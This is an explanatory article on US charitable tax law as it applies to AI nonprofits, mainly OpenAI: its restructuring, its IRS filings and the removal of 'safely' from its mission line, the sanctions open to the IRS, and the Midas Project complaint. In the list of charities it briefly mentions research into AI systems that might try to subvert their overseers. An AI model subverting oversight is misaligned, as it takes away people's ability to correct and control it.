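# Tax-exempt AI nonprofits and the legal enforcement of promises to deploy AI safely

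## What charitable status is, and which AI organisations have it

In the United States, an organisation that commits itself to a charitable purpose can obtain exemption from federal income tax, and its donors can usually deduct their gifts from their taxable income. Several organisations that build or study artificial intelligence (AI) have this status. The best known is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It began as a nonprofit in 2015, and a charity still controls its commercial business. For years, OpenAI explicitly promised safety in its annual filings with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

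An organisation may gain a tax exemption by promising to develop AI for the public good. Whether anyone can hold it to that promise depends on which body of law the promise falls under and who has the right to enforce that law. Both depend on the organisation's legal form. The terms "nonprofit", "tax-exempt" and "public benefit corporation" have different meanings, though people use them as if they meant much the same thing.

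### Nonprofit, exempt organisation and public benefit corporation

A nonprofit corporation is created under state law when its founders file a certificate of incorporation, which states its purposes. A nonprofit may charge for its work, pay salaries and end the year with a surplus, but it may not distribute that surplus to the people who own or run it. OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in December 2015 to "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". They also pledged that the corporation would not be "organized for the private gain of any person", according to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

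Tax exemption is a separate, federal matter. Section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code exempts organisations that pursue charitable, scientific, educational or similar purposes. An organisation applies on Form 1023, and if the IRS accepts the application under the tests set out in the next section, it issues a determination letter recognising the exemption. The federal statute has its own rule that no part of the organisation's net earnings may go to insiders.

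A nonprofit can exist without tax exemption, as OpenAI did for some months. During that time, a charity called YC.org acted as its fiscal sponsor, which is an exempt organisation that accepts gifts on behalf of a project without exempt status. Musk, a co-founder and one of the largest early donors, made his first contributions through YC.org.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that has shareholders, pays income tax and can pay out whatever it earns. Unlike the directors of an ordinary corporation, its directors must balance the shareholders' interests with a public benefit stated in its certificate of incorporation. *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public* describes the PBC, OpenAI's new form, as a company with a social mission that can also earn unlimited returns for investors.

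Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, not a charity. It therefore has no charitable tax exemption for the IRS to withdraw, and its investors bought shares rather than making donations.

| | Nonprofit corporation | 501(c)(3) organisation | Public benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the status comes from | State incorporation | Federal tax law | State incorporation |
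| Who may receive profits | No owners or insiders | No owners or insiders | Shareholders |
| Federal income tax | Owed, unless exempt | Exempt, except on unrelated business income | Owed |
| Gifts deductible | Not without exemption | Usually | No |
| AI example | OpenAI, Inc. from 2015 | OpenAI, Inc. from 2016, now the OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic; OpenAI Group PBC |

### What the exemption is worth

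The exemption itself saves little for a young research laboratory that lives on gifts and spends them, because gifts are not taxable income and there is hardly any profit to tax. The deduction for donors matters more. In 2016 and 2017 the top federal rate on personal income was 39.6 per cent, so a fully deductible gift of $5 million could cut a donor's tax bill by as much as $1.98 million, a cost that in effect fell on other taxpayers. Charitable status also gives a laboratory access to money from foundations and donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity from which a donor recommends grants. Once OpenAI had its exemption, Musk gave through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. His total contributions were about $38 million.

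Tax exemption is worth more when a charity sells shares that have risen sharply in value. An ordinary corporation pays 21 per cent federal tax on its gains, so it would owe about $2.1 billion if it sold $10 billion of stock that had cost it almost nothing. A public charity would generally owe nothing on the same sale.

In return for its tax exemption, an organisation must keep the money and property it is given in the charitable sector. If it becomes a for-profit company, it generally has to pay another charity fair market value for those assets, as Beaty (2024) explained for the Associated Press in *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure*. This rule is why OpenAI could not simply become a for-profit company, and why so much of the later argument was about what the nonprofit owned and what its control was worth.

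### Who oversees what

Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA who has studied OpenAI, told Beaty that when a charity and its for-profit partner conflict, the charitable purpose must always take precedence. She said the board of directors is primarily responsible for ensuring this, followed by regulators and the courts.

The IRS grants tax-exempt status, receives the annual public return (Form 990), and can revoke the exemption or tax improper payments to insiders. It checks whether the organisation serves an exempt purpose and whether anyone is profiting improperly, but it cannot order a laboratory to delay a model's release.

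State attorneys general protect charitable assets on the public's behalf. A charity has no shareholders to hold it to account, and when its intended beneficiary is humanity, no particular person is the obvious one to sue if it neglects its purpose. OpenAI answers to the attorneys general of Delaware, because it incorporated there, and California, because it operates there. They can investigate, sue, or negotiate terms under threat of a lawsuit, as both did before OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

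Courts have the strongest remedies, but they can act only when someone sues who has standing, the legal right to bring the claim. Judge Gonzalez Rogers noted that in California only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust until 1964, when the state's supreme court also allowed suits by people with a "sufficient special interest", such as trustees. She accepted that a donor could qualify too. An ordinary ChatGPT user or a worried member of the public does not qualify, but can complain to an attorney general, who does not have to act.

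Consumer-protection law, rather than any of these rules, governs what a company tells its customers. It applies both to charities' subsidiaries and to ordinary companies such as Anthropic.

### AI organisations with charitable status

Organisations with 501(c)(3) status do quite different kinds of AI work:

- The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen set up in Seattle in 2014, trains language models and publishes their weights, code and training data.
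- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley dates from 2000. It spent most of its history on the mathematics of keeping advanced AI under control, and now mainly makes the public case for halting the race to superintelligence.
- The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco carries out technical research, runs courses and organises public statements on AI risk.
- METR, also in Berkeley, measures how long and how difficult a task an AI model can complete on its own.
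- Redwood Research studies how to get useful work safely out of AI systems that might be trying to subvert the people overseeing them.
- The OpenAI Foundation, which Charity Navigator, a service that rates charities, lists as a 501(c)(3) organisation, controls OpenAI's commercial company and makes grants.

A promise to deploy AI safely matters most for an organisation that releases models or controls a company that does. Of the six listed here, those are Ai2 and the OpenAI Foundation. If METR drifted from its mission, the complaint would be about misused research money rather than a dangerous product. The same legal rules cover all six, but OpenAI is the one to which regulators and litigants have applied them.

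### OpenAI's structure, 2015 to 2025

OpenAI applied for tax exemption in September 2016 and received it that year. By 2017 its founders had concluded that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would take far more capital than donors would give. A charity cannot sell shares in itself, but it can own or control a taxable company that sells its own shares, and OpenAI did this.

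On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" subsidiary. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a ceiling, and the nonprofit would receive the rest. An OpenAI witness put the ceiling "north of $250 billion", according to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, with rights to as much as $20 billion in profits. When it agreed to invest another $10 billion in January 2023, the cap on profits from that investment began at $60 billion and was to grow by 20 per cent a year from 2025, enough to double it in under four years.

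When OpenAI created the new subsidiary, it also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property developed up to then out of the nonprofit. This transfer mattered at least as much as the cap, because the charity no longer did the work its mission described and could keep its promise only by controlling a company that did.

That control was hard to reconcile with the business. In February 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shared with Microsoft a restructuring plan that included removing the nonprofit from formal control to "mitigate private benefit risk". Private benefit is the tax lawyers' term for a charity serving private interests, which can threaten its charitable status.

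In December 2024, OpenAI published *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, which said that investors wanted conventional equity and proposed turning the for-profit arm into a Delaware public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The American Bazaar later wrote that the change would have shifted authority away from the nonprofit. OpenAI reversed course in May 2025 and said that the nonprofit would stay in control. By September, according to an OpenAI statement, it was also promising the nonprofit an equity stake worth more than $100 billion.

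OpenAI completed its final restructuring, which it calls the recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. Delaware's attorney general had issued a statement of no objection. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, won concessions on safety and on the use of charitable assets, then told Fortune that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan.

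### What the Foundation now holds

At closing, the Foundation held 26 per cent of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. All now own the same kind of stock. The Foundation therefore shares in any increase in the company's value, whereas the old nonprofit had to wait for investors to reach their caps. But it has given up its claim to the returns beyond those caps. To make up some of the difference, it has a warrant, a right to acquire more shares, which yields significant additional equity if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

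The Foundation's holding has grown quickly on paper. Its first tax filing since the restructuring valued the holding at about $167 billion on 31 December 2025, with $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. That made the Foundation the country's largest charity by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). In February 2026 the company raised $110 billion, and OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) put the stake at over $180 billion. By May OpenAI's figure was about $200 billion, according to the Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion*. The 26 per cent stake dates from October 2025, and the new shares issued since will have diluted it unless the Foundation bought some of them.

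Very little of this is money the Foundation can spend. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and gave away about $41 million during the year. Private foundations, one of the two classes of 501(c)(3) organisation, typically depend on one donor or family and must pay out roughly 5 per cent of their investment assets each year. On $167 billion, that would be more than $8 billion. The Foundation is a public charity, the other class, and has no such minimum.

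The Foundation's voting power matters more to the safety promise than its wealth does. It alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, whatever percentage of the shares it holds. But at closing, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so largely the same people were responsible for supervising the business and running it. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition of nonprofits, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* whether the Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". OpenAI committed to having a second director serve only on the Foundation's board within a year, and in September 2026 the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, was joining its board.

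## How the IRS decides that an AI organisation is charitable

To qualify under section 501(c)(3), an organisation must be "organized and operated exclusively" for exempt purposes. Treasury Regulation 1.501(c)(3)-1 splits this requirement into an organisational test, which covers the founding document, and an operational test, which covers what the organisation does. An applicant must pass both, so good conduct cannot make up for a defective founding document.

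Neither test requires a research organisation to be careful with what it builds. A promise of safety matters in tax law only as part of the organisation's own description of its purposes and plans, so its legal effect depends on which document contains it.

### What the founding document must contain

The certificate of incorporation, which some states call the articles, must limit the corporation to exempt purposes and must not authorise other activities except as an insubstantial part of its activities. The stated purposes can be as broad as those listed in section 501(c)(3). An AI charity could state that it exists for "scientific purposes" within the meaning of that section, without mentioning AI, humanity or safety.

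The organisation must also dedicate its assets to exempt purposes. It does so if its founding document or state law requires that, when it dissolves, its remaining assets go to another exempt purpose or to a government for public use.

OpenAI's certificate, filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015, follows the standard pattern. OpenAI attached a copy to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general. Article Third limits the corporation to "charitable and/or educational purposes". It does not list science, but the regulation counts the advancement of science as charitable. Under Article Fifth, the corporation's property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes, and no private person may benefit from its income or assets. Whatever remains at dissolution goes to another 501(c)(3) organisation or to a government.

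Lawyers reuse the clause dedicating assets to charitable purposes from one charity to the next, but it still has consequences. In December 2024, a California deputy attorney general cited the dedication of OpenAI's assets in a letter asking how OpenAI planned to move them out of the nonprofit (The Markup, 2025). The clause gets most of its force from state law on charitable assets.

### What the organisation must do

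An organisation counts as operating "exclusively" for exempt purposes, and so passes the operational test, if it engages primarily in activities that accomplish those purposes. It fails if more than an insubstantial part of its activities serves some other purpose.

The leading case is *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945). The bureau taught consumers to recognise fraud and claimed exemption from social security taxes as an educational body. The Supreme Court denied the exemption because the bureau also existed to promote a profitable business community. The Court held that a single substantial non-exempt purpose destroys the exemption, however important the exempt purposes are. It set no percentage for "substantial", so the IRS has to judge from the facts of each case.

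The test is hard to apply to a charity that has moved its work into a company. In its Form 990 for 2024, OpenAI reported that the nonprofit had one employee and spent about $7.7 million on its programmes, nearly all of it on grants. It also listed accomplishments "through its control of the OpenAI for-profit entities", including early research on the video model Sora, the free release of a model called o1-mini and a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory. The nonprofit would be a small and uncontroversial charity if judged on its grants alone, but it is harder to decide how far the company's work counts as the nonprofit's.

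### When AI research counts as scientific

To qualify as scientific, an organisation must carry out research in the public interest. The regulation excludes work that ordinarily accompanies commercial operations, such as routine product testing. Research is in the public interest if the organisation makes the results available to everyone on a nondiscriminatory basis, does the work for a government, or directs it toward benefiting the public. One of the regulation's examples of public benefit is publishing findings where any interested reader can get them.

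An institute as open with its models as Ai2 easily fits this description. An organisation that tests unreleased models for the companies that make them would find it harder to show that it qualifies, because its work could look like product testing under contract. Publishing its methods and findings would help. The statute also lists "testing for public safety" as a separate exempt purpose, but donors cannot deduct gifts to an organisation that qualifies only under that purpose.

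A research organisation also does not qualify as scientific if it keeps control of more than an insubstantial share of the patents, copyrights, processes or formulae that its research produces and does not make them available to the public. This rule favours openness, which can conflict with safety. A laboratory that withholds a model's weights because it considers them dangerous would have to argue that secrecy serves the public. The regulation gives that argument little support, although it does allow an exclusive licence when the public could not benefit any other way.

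Giving technology away does not always qualify an organisation for exemption either. In 2014 the IRS refused exemption to the Yorba Foundation, which wrote open-source desktop software, partly because anyone could use its programs for any purpose, including a commercial one. That refusal set no precedent. The IRS approved the application from OpenAI, which described itself as a "scientific research organization", in about two months.

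### Commercial activity and private benefit

A charity may run a business, even a large one, if the business furthers its exempt purpose. Courts become suspicious when a charity sets its prices to make a profit, competes with ordinary companies and builds up large surpluses. An AI charity that sold chatbot subscriptions at market rates would raise all three concerns, which is one reason to put such a business in a taxable subsidiary.

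The subsidiary's investors then raise the problem of private benefit. Tax law distinguishes this from inurement, in which insiders such as founders and directors take a charity's earnings. Inurement is banned outright, though insiders may receive reasonable pay. Private benefit can go to anyone, and is allowed only when it is incidental to the charity's work. In *American Campaign Academy v. Commissioner* (1989), the Tax Court denied exemption to a school that trained political campaign workers. The teaching was genuine and no insider took the school's earnings. But its graduates went overwhelmingly to Republican campaigns, and the court held that the benefit to the party was too large to be incidental.

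In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, arguing among other things that OpenAI was violating its tax-exempt status. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) argued that private gains for employees and investors did not amount to improper private benefit, because OpenAI needed talent and capital to pursue its mission. It compared OpenAI to the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the company behind the Firefox browser. The comparison is weak on this point because the Mozilla Foundation owns all of its company, whereas OpenAI's investors held rights to tens of billions of dollars in profits.

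The lawyers had a better argument about control. They pointed out that OpenAI had told investors its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit. The IRS had looked for this kind of term in Revenue Ruling 98-15 (1998), which concerns charities that put their hospitals into joint companies with for-profit partners. In the ruling's first example, the charity appoints a majority of the board and the governing documents put charitable purposes above profit, so the charity keeps its exemption. In the second, the charity shares control equally with its partner and leaves management to the partner's affiliate, so it loses the exemption.

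The IRS's analysis also depends on the company's legal form. Tax law generally treats a partnership's business as its partners' business, so OpenAI LP's activities counted as the nonprofit's own. It generally treats a corporation as separate from its shareholders, provided that the corporation is a genuine business and the parent does not run it day to day. OpenAI Group PBC is a corporation, so the recapitalisation probably made the nonprofit's exemption easier to defend. It probably also moved decisions about releasing models further from what the operational test examines.

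California did not rule on the tax question. In their response, OpenAI's lawyers quoted an earlier statement by the attorney general's office that such matters were to "be determined by the Internal Revenue Service".

### What statements in Form 1023 bind an organisation to

An applicant describes its past, present and planned activities on Form 1023, and an officer or other authorised person signs it under penalties of perjury. The IRS usually decides from these papers alone.

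Under Treasury Regulation 1.501(a)-1, an organisation may rely on its determination letter as long as there is no substantial change in its "character, purposes, or methods of operation". It cannot rely on a letter that it obtained by omitting or misstating a material fact. The tax ruling is therefore conditional on the statements in the application. If they stop being materially accurate, the organisation can no longer rely on the letter, and the IRS can re-examine its tax-exempt status and, in a serious case, revoke it.

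Whether a departure from the application has this effect depends on whether the change is substantial and whether the organisation would still pass the tests as it now operates. For example, a laboratory that told the IRS it would build a robot but built a chatbot instead could still pass, because both projects could be scientific research in the public interest. The change is more serious if a laboratory promised to give its research away and then began selling it, because its claim to be charitable may have depended on giving the research away.

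Form 1023 is a request to the government for a tax ruling, not a contract with the public. It gives members of the public no right to sue if the applicant later acts differently from how it said it would. However, federal law requires an exempt organisation to show its application to anyone who asks, and members of the public may be able to use it as evidence in a claim under another law.

OpenAI's two-page determination letter, dated 3 November 2016, does not mention safety. It classifies the organisation as a public charity and backdates the exemption to 8 December 2015, the day of incorporation. The letter is marked "No" for an addendum, which the IRS could have used to attach terms specific to OpenAI.

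### What OpenAI told the IRS in 2016

OpenAI gave its 2016 application to the Associated Press, whose reporters quoted it at length in ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. The research plans were to train an AI agent to solve a wide variety of games, build a robot for housework and develop technology that could "follow complex instructions in natural language". OpenAI also described how it would operate:

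- It had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit organisations.
- It did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment".
- It intended to make its research freely available "on a nondiscriminatory basis", and to release software under open-source licences.
- It would keep ownership of the intellectual property it developed.

The phrase "on a nondiscriminatory basis" comes from the Treasury regulation on scientific research. OpenAI's promise of free access was part of its legal case for exemption, because without that promise, its plan to keep its intellectual property could have counted against it under the rule on patents and copyrights.

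Safety had a much smaller role. None of the passages that the Associated Press quoted contains a promise to deploy AI safely. The application may have included a general statement about safety, because California invites charities to reuse the description from their federal application on its registration form, and OpenAI wrote on that form of a general aspiration, that it "wants to help the world build safe AI technology". In 2016 OpenAI told the IRS that it had no plans for commercial products, so it had little reason to promise anything about how it would deploy them.

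OpenAI later changed its methods of operation substantially by forming a for-profit partnership, selling commercial products and keeping the weights of its leading models private. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Associated Press that its mission had stayed the same while its way of pursuing it changed, and that products helped people use AI to solve problems. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, saw nothing improper in plans that developed after the application. He said OpenAI had to report the changes on its annual returns and had done so. The IRS does not approve a reported change by accepting the return.

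### "Safely" in the certificate, the application and the annual return

The purpose clause of OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation commits it to funding AI research, development and distribution, and adds that "the resulting technology will benefit the public". The certificate also states that the corporation will seek to open-source technology "when applicable", but it does not contain the word "safely".

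OpenAI amended the certificate in April 2020. *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter opposing the restructuring OpenAI then planned, quotes the new purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". That statement does not include "safely" either. The letter reproduces only parts of the amended clause, so the word may appear elsewhere in the clause. Its position would matter, because a sentence about what the corporation may do binds it less than a statement of its purpose.

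A corporation can change its legal purpose by amending its certificate of incorporation. Under the bylaws OpenAI adopted in January 2016, the members had to approve any amendment, and the members were the directors, so no outsider had a vote. The new purpose must still be exempt, and the organisation must report significant changes on its next Form 990. State law may also require it to use the assets it already owns for the earlier purpose.

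OpenAI accepted in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) (the "California agreement") that its mission is the one "codified in its Certificate of Incorporation". The nonprofit's board must carry out the charitable purpose in accordance with that certificate, so the certificate's wording matters more than any other description of the mission.

An organisation cannot revise its Form 1023 narrative after the IRS has ruled on it. If the organisation later departs from the narrative, the consequences for its determination letter are those already described.

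The mission line on Form 990 is much easier to change. Each year the IRS asks the organisation to briefly describe its mission or main activities, and the organisation can rewrite that description without the agency's permission. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) compared the mission lines from every OpenAI return for 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | Stated aim | Wording about safety |
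|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | "Advance digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity | "Help the world build safe AI technology" |
| 2021 | "Build general-purpose artificial intelligence" that benefits humanity | "Develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022–2023 | Build AI that "safely benefits humanity" | "Safely", together with the 2021 wording |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | None |

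"Safely" was in the mission line for only two years. The promise that OpenAI itself would deploy AI responsibly first appeared slightly earlier, in the 2021 return. The 2024 version also dropped "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had been there from the start.

Willison writes that the line has "actual legal weight", because the IRS can use it to judge whether an organisation is keeping to its mission. That is right, but the line carries weight only as evidence. An officer signs the return under penalties of perjury, and an examiner may compare the line with what the organisation did. The line does not amend the certificate or add conditions to the determination letter. OpenAI therefore neither created a legal duty to deploy AI safely by inserting "safely" for 2022 nor removed one by deleting the word for 2024. The 2024 line matches the purpose quoted from the 2020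 certificate more closely than the earlier lines did.

The deletion could still matter in a dispute about what "benefits all of humanity" means. Anyone arguing that the phrase implies safe development can cite the mission lines for 2022 and 2023, but no longer the one for 2024. Altman also told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that the directors' duty was to further the mission of "safe AGI that is broadly beneficial". According to *Not for Private Gain*, Delaware courts consider such outside evidence only if the certificate is ambiguous, while California courts consider it whenever the words could reasonably have the proposed meaning.

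### Whether OpenAI lost its exemption

Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed the deletion in the 2024 return and wrote that it coincided with OpenAI's "transformation from a nonprofit organization into a business". Gioino (2026) wrote in Fortune that OpenAI had "restructured into a for-profit company" and removed all safety language from its mission statement. A reader could easily conclude that the charity had ceased to exist or given up its tax exemption.

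The return contradicts that conclusion. OpenAI filed it as a 501(c)(3) public charity, under the name "OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc", and answered "No" when asked whether it had dissolved and whether it had disposed of more than a quarter of its net assets. Those answers cover 2024, before the recapitalisation, but the signature is dated 17 November 2025, almost three weeks after the recapitalisation closed. The for-profit arm, not the nonprofit, became a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI says the nonprofit still controls it.

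Ebrahim and Gioino were right to connect the new wording with the restructuring, since OpenAI signed the return so soon afterwards. But OpenAI still used safety language elsewhere in the return. In describing the year's activities, it said it had formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a board committee that oversees safety decisions, because of the importance of building AI that "safely benefits humanity".

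A charity does not lose its exemption by rewriting its mission line. The exemption ends only if the IRS revokes it or if the charity fails to file its required returns for three years in a row, which triggers automatic revocation.

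## What the IRS can do when an exempt organisation departs from its mission

The IRS's heaviest sanction is revoking an organisation's tax exemption. The agency can also tax insiders who take too much from a charity, tax a business that has little to do with the charity's purpose, or reclassify a public charity as a private foundation, which brings stricter rules. A careless release of an AI model does not by itself trigger any of these measures.

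| Sanction | Trigger | Who pays | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | The charity no longer passes the tests for exemption | The charity | 21% federal tax on profits; donors lose their deductions |
| Section 4958 taxes | A public charity gives an insider more than fair value | The insider, and managers who knowingly took part | 25% of the excess, then 200% if the insider does not correct it; 10% for managers, up to $20,000 |
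| Unrelated business income tax | The charity regularly runs a business unrelated to its purpose | The charity | 21% of that business's profit |
| Reclassification as a private foundation | Too little of the charity's support comes from the public | The charity, and sometimes its insiders | 1.39% tax on investment income; penalty taxes for breaking foundation rules |

### Revocation

The IRS normally begins with an examination, or audit. If the examiner concludes that the charity no longer qualifies for exemption, the IRS proposes revocation, which the charity can contest before the agency's appeals office. After a final adverse letter, the charity has 90 days to ask a federal court to declare that it still qualifies. Only the charity can bring this suit under section 7428 of the tax code.

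If a charity has operated in a way materially different from what it told the IRS, the agency can revoke its exemption retroactively, from the date of the change. A laboratory that promised open research on its Form 1023 and later sold closed products could lose several years of exemption. The back taxes would usually cover fewer years, because a Form 990 filed in good faith starts a three-year limit on assessing income tax.

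Those taxes might also be small. OpenAI reported gross receipts of $691,271 for the nonprofit in 2024. A 21 per cent tax on that sum would be about $145,000 even with no deductions, leaving aside the nonprofit's share of the loss-making business. The Foundation could owe much more on shares it has not yet sold. If it lost its exemption and then sold a $200 billion stake that had cost it almost nothing, it could owe up to $42 billion. That money would come out of the charity's endowment. OpenAI Group, which releases the models, is already a taxable company and would owe nothing extra.

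### Control of a business shared with investors

Under Revenue Ruling 98-15, a charity can lose its exemption by handing control of its main activity to investors. Two hospital cases show how courts apply this principle.

In *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner* (1999), the nonprofit's only activity was its share in a partnership with a for-profit company to run a surgery centre. Each side chose half of the managing directors, and an affiliate of the company ran the centre under a long contract. The agreements did not oblige the partnership to put charitable aims ahead of profit. The Tax Court held that the nonprofit had given up effective control and did not qualify for exemption, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2001.

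*St. David's Health Care System v. United States* (2003) was a closer case. A Texas charity had put its hospitals into a partnership with HCA, a for-profit hospital chain, and kept the right to appoint half of the governing board. The partnership agreement required the hospitals to serve the community, and the charity could remove the chief executive. The appeals court still refused to rule for the charity without a trial. The charity could block proposals with half the votes, but it was less clear that it could make the partnership do anything HCA opposed. A jury found for the charity in 2004.

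A charity has more freedom if the joint business is a small part of its work. In Revenue Ruling 2004-51, a university and a for-profit business each owned half of a company that offered video training to teachers. The university kept its exemption because the venture was an insubstantial part of its activities, and the university alone controlled the content and standards of the courses. An AI institute with a minor commercial venture could make a similar argument if it kept control of the research.

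OpenAI's nonprofit had moved nearly all its staff and technology into the partnership, so the venture was not a minor part of its activities. On paper, it had stronger control than the nonprofit in either hospital case, because it governed the whole business and investors had agreed that the mission came first. Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, told Fortune (2024) that this priority was probably one reason why neither the IRS nor an attorney general had publicly challenged OpenAI.

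Courts also look at who has control in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, then reinstated him within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. An IRS examiner could cite the dismissal as evidence that the board had power over the business, or the reinstatement as evidence that it could not use that power.

The recapitalisation made this line of cases less directly relevant, because the business is now a corporation rather than a partnership. The Foundation also has stronger appointment rights than St. David's had, since its Class N shares let it choose the company's whole board. The Foundation's ability to supervise the company is less certain. Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign behind the 2025 open letter of that name, found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the business.

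The control test is only indirectly connected with safety. If OpenAI Group released a model over the Foundation's objections, that would be evidence that the charity had lost control, but the Foundation would still pass the test if it approved a reckless release itself.

### Taxes on insiders who receive too much

Before 1996, when an insider took an excessive payment from a public charity, the IRS had few options other than revoking the charity's exemption or doing nothing. Revocation punished the charity, even though it was the victim. Congress then added section 4958, which the IRS's *Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions* describes as an "intermediate sanction". It applies when a public charity gives an insider a benefit worth more than what the insider provides in return.

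According to the statutory text in PolicyRisk's *Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions*, insiders are people who could exercise substantial influence over the charity at any time in the previous five years, their family members, and companies in which these people hold more than 35 per cent of the votes.

Suppose an AI charity pays one of its directors $10 million for a software business worth $7 million. The excess benefit is $3 million, and the rates in the IRS's *Intermediate sanctions* give the following results:

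- The director owes 25 per cent of the excess, or $750,000, and must also return the $3 million with interest.
- If the director has not done so by the time the IRS assesses the tax or sends formal notice of it, a further tax of 200 per cent applies. That is $6 million, making $6.75 million in all. The IRS can cancel the 200 per cent tax if the director repays within a final 90-day period.
- If the director returns only $2 million, the 200 per cent tax applies to the missing $1 million and comes to $2 million, ignoring interest.
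- Directors and officers who knowingly approved the purchase owe 10 per cent of the excess. That would be $300,000, but the law caps it at $20,000 for the whole transaction, and they share the liability.

The cap makes the managers' tax a weak deterrent for a wealthy laboratory. Managers also escape the tax if they relied on a professional's reasoned written opinion or opposed the deal. A charity can protect the insider too, by having directors with no stake in the deal approve the price, rely on comparable prices and record their reasons at the time. The IRS must then presume that the price is fair unless it can show otherwise.

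Section 4958 also covers benefits that a charity provides indirectly, through a company it controls. Under the Treasury regulations, a charity controls a corporation if it owns more than half of the stock by vote or by value. The Foundation owns far less than half of OpenAI Group by value, but its Class N shares alone elect the directors, so it probably meets the test by vote. An overpriced contract between OpenAI Group and a Foundation director could therefore make the director personally liable for tax.

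The IRS's *Excise tax on excess benefit transactions* states that the agency may propose revoking a charity's tax-exempt status whether or not it imposes the excise taxes. The agency considers how large the excess benefit was compared with the charity's exempt work, whether the conduct was repeated, and whether the charity has corrected it and added safeguards.

### The Midas Project's complaint

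The best-known tax complaint against OpenAI was mostly about insiders. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, filed it with the IRS in 2025, after OpenAI dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit from control. According to TipRanks' *OpenAI Hit With IRS Complaint Over Alleged Tax Violations*, the group objected to Altman being both a director of the nonprofit and head of its business, and alleged that he stood to gain from OpenAI's deals with companies he had invested in.

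The complaint named three other directors. Bret Taylor, the chairman, ran Sierra AI, which resold OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo's company Quora was an OpenAI customer, and Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm owned data centres whose value was rising with demand for AI. Tyler Johnston, who leads the Midas Project, told TechStory that OpenAI had admitted to "making restructuring decisions on behalf of investors".

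These are conflicts of interest, which tax law permits if the charity manages them. Serving on both boards is not a violation. If Quora paid the same price as other customers, D'Angelo received no excess benefit. The IRS would need contracts and valuations showing that an insider had received more than fair value, and the complainants had no power to obtain them. The broader charge, that OpenAI ran its business for investors, falls under the ban on private benefit that is more than incidental.

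OpenAI had already rejected that charge in its May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, writing that it had changed its structure to pursue the mission "in the face of intense competition from for-profit companies". The letter predates the complaint, so it does not address the specific deals.

The IRS has not announced a result. This does not show that it cleared OpenAI, because it could have opened or closed an examination without telling the public.

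### Tax on unrelated business income

A charity owes tax on profits from a business it regularly carries on that is not substantially related to its exempt purpose. A business does not count as related just because the charity needs the money for good works. If an AI safety institute rented out spare computing power to film studios, it would probably owe 21 per cent of the profit. It would not owe the tax on fees for a course in AI safety if teaching that subject was part of its purpose. Charities report unrelated business income on Form 990-T.

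A charity can pay the tax on unrelated business income and continue the business. Its exemption is at risk only if the unrelated work becomes a substantial part of what it does. An AI product can also be related to the charity's purpose and still be dangerous, because the rule depends on how the business relates to that purpose, not on how carefully the charity runs it.

OpenAI's change of form also affects how its nonprofit is taxed. While the business was a partnership, the nonprofit would have owed tax on its share of any unrelated profit. The Foundation's income from OpenAI Group should now come mainly from dividends and share sales, which that tax generally excludes. OpenAI Group pays ordinary corporate tax on its own profits.

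### What would change if the Foundation were a private foundation

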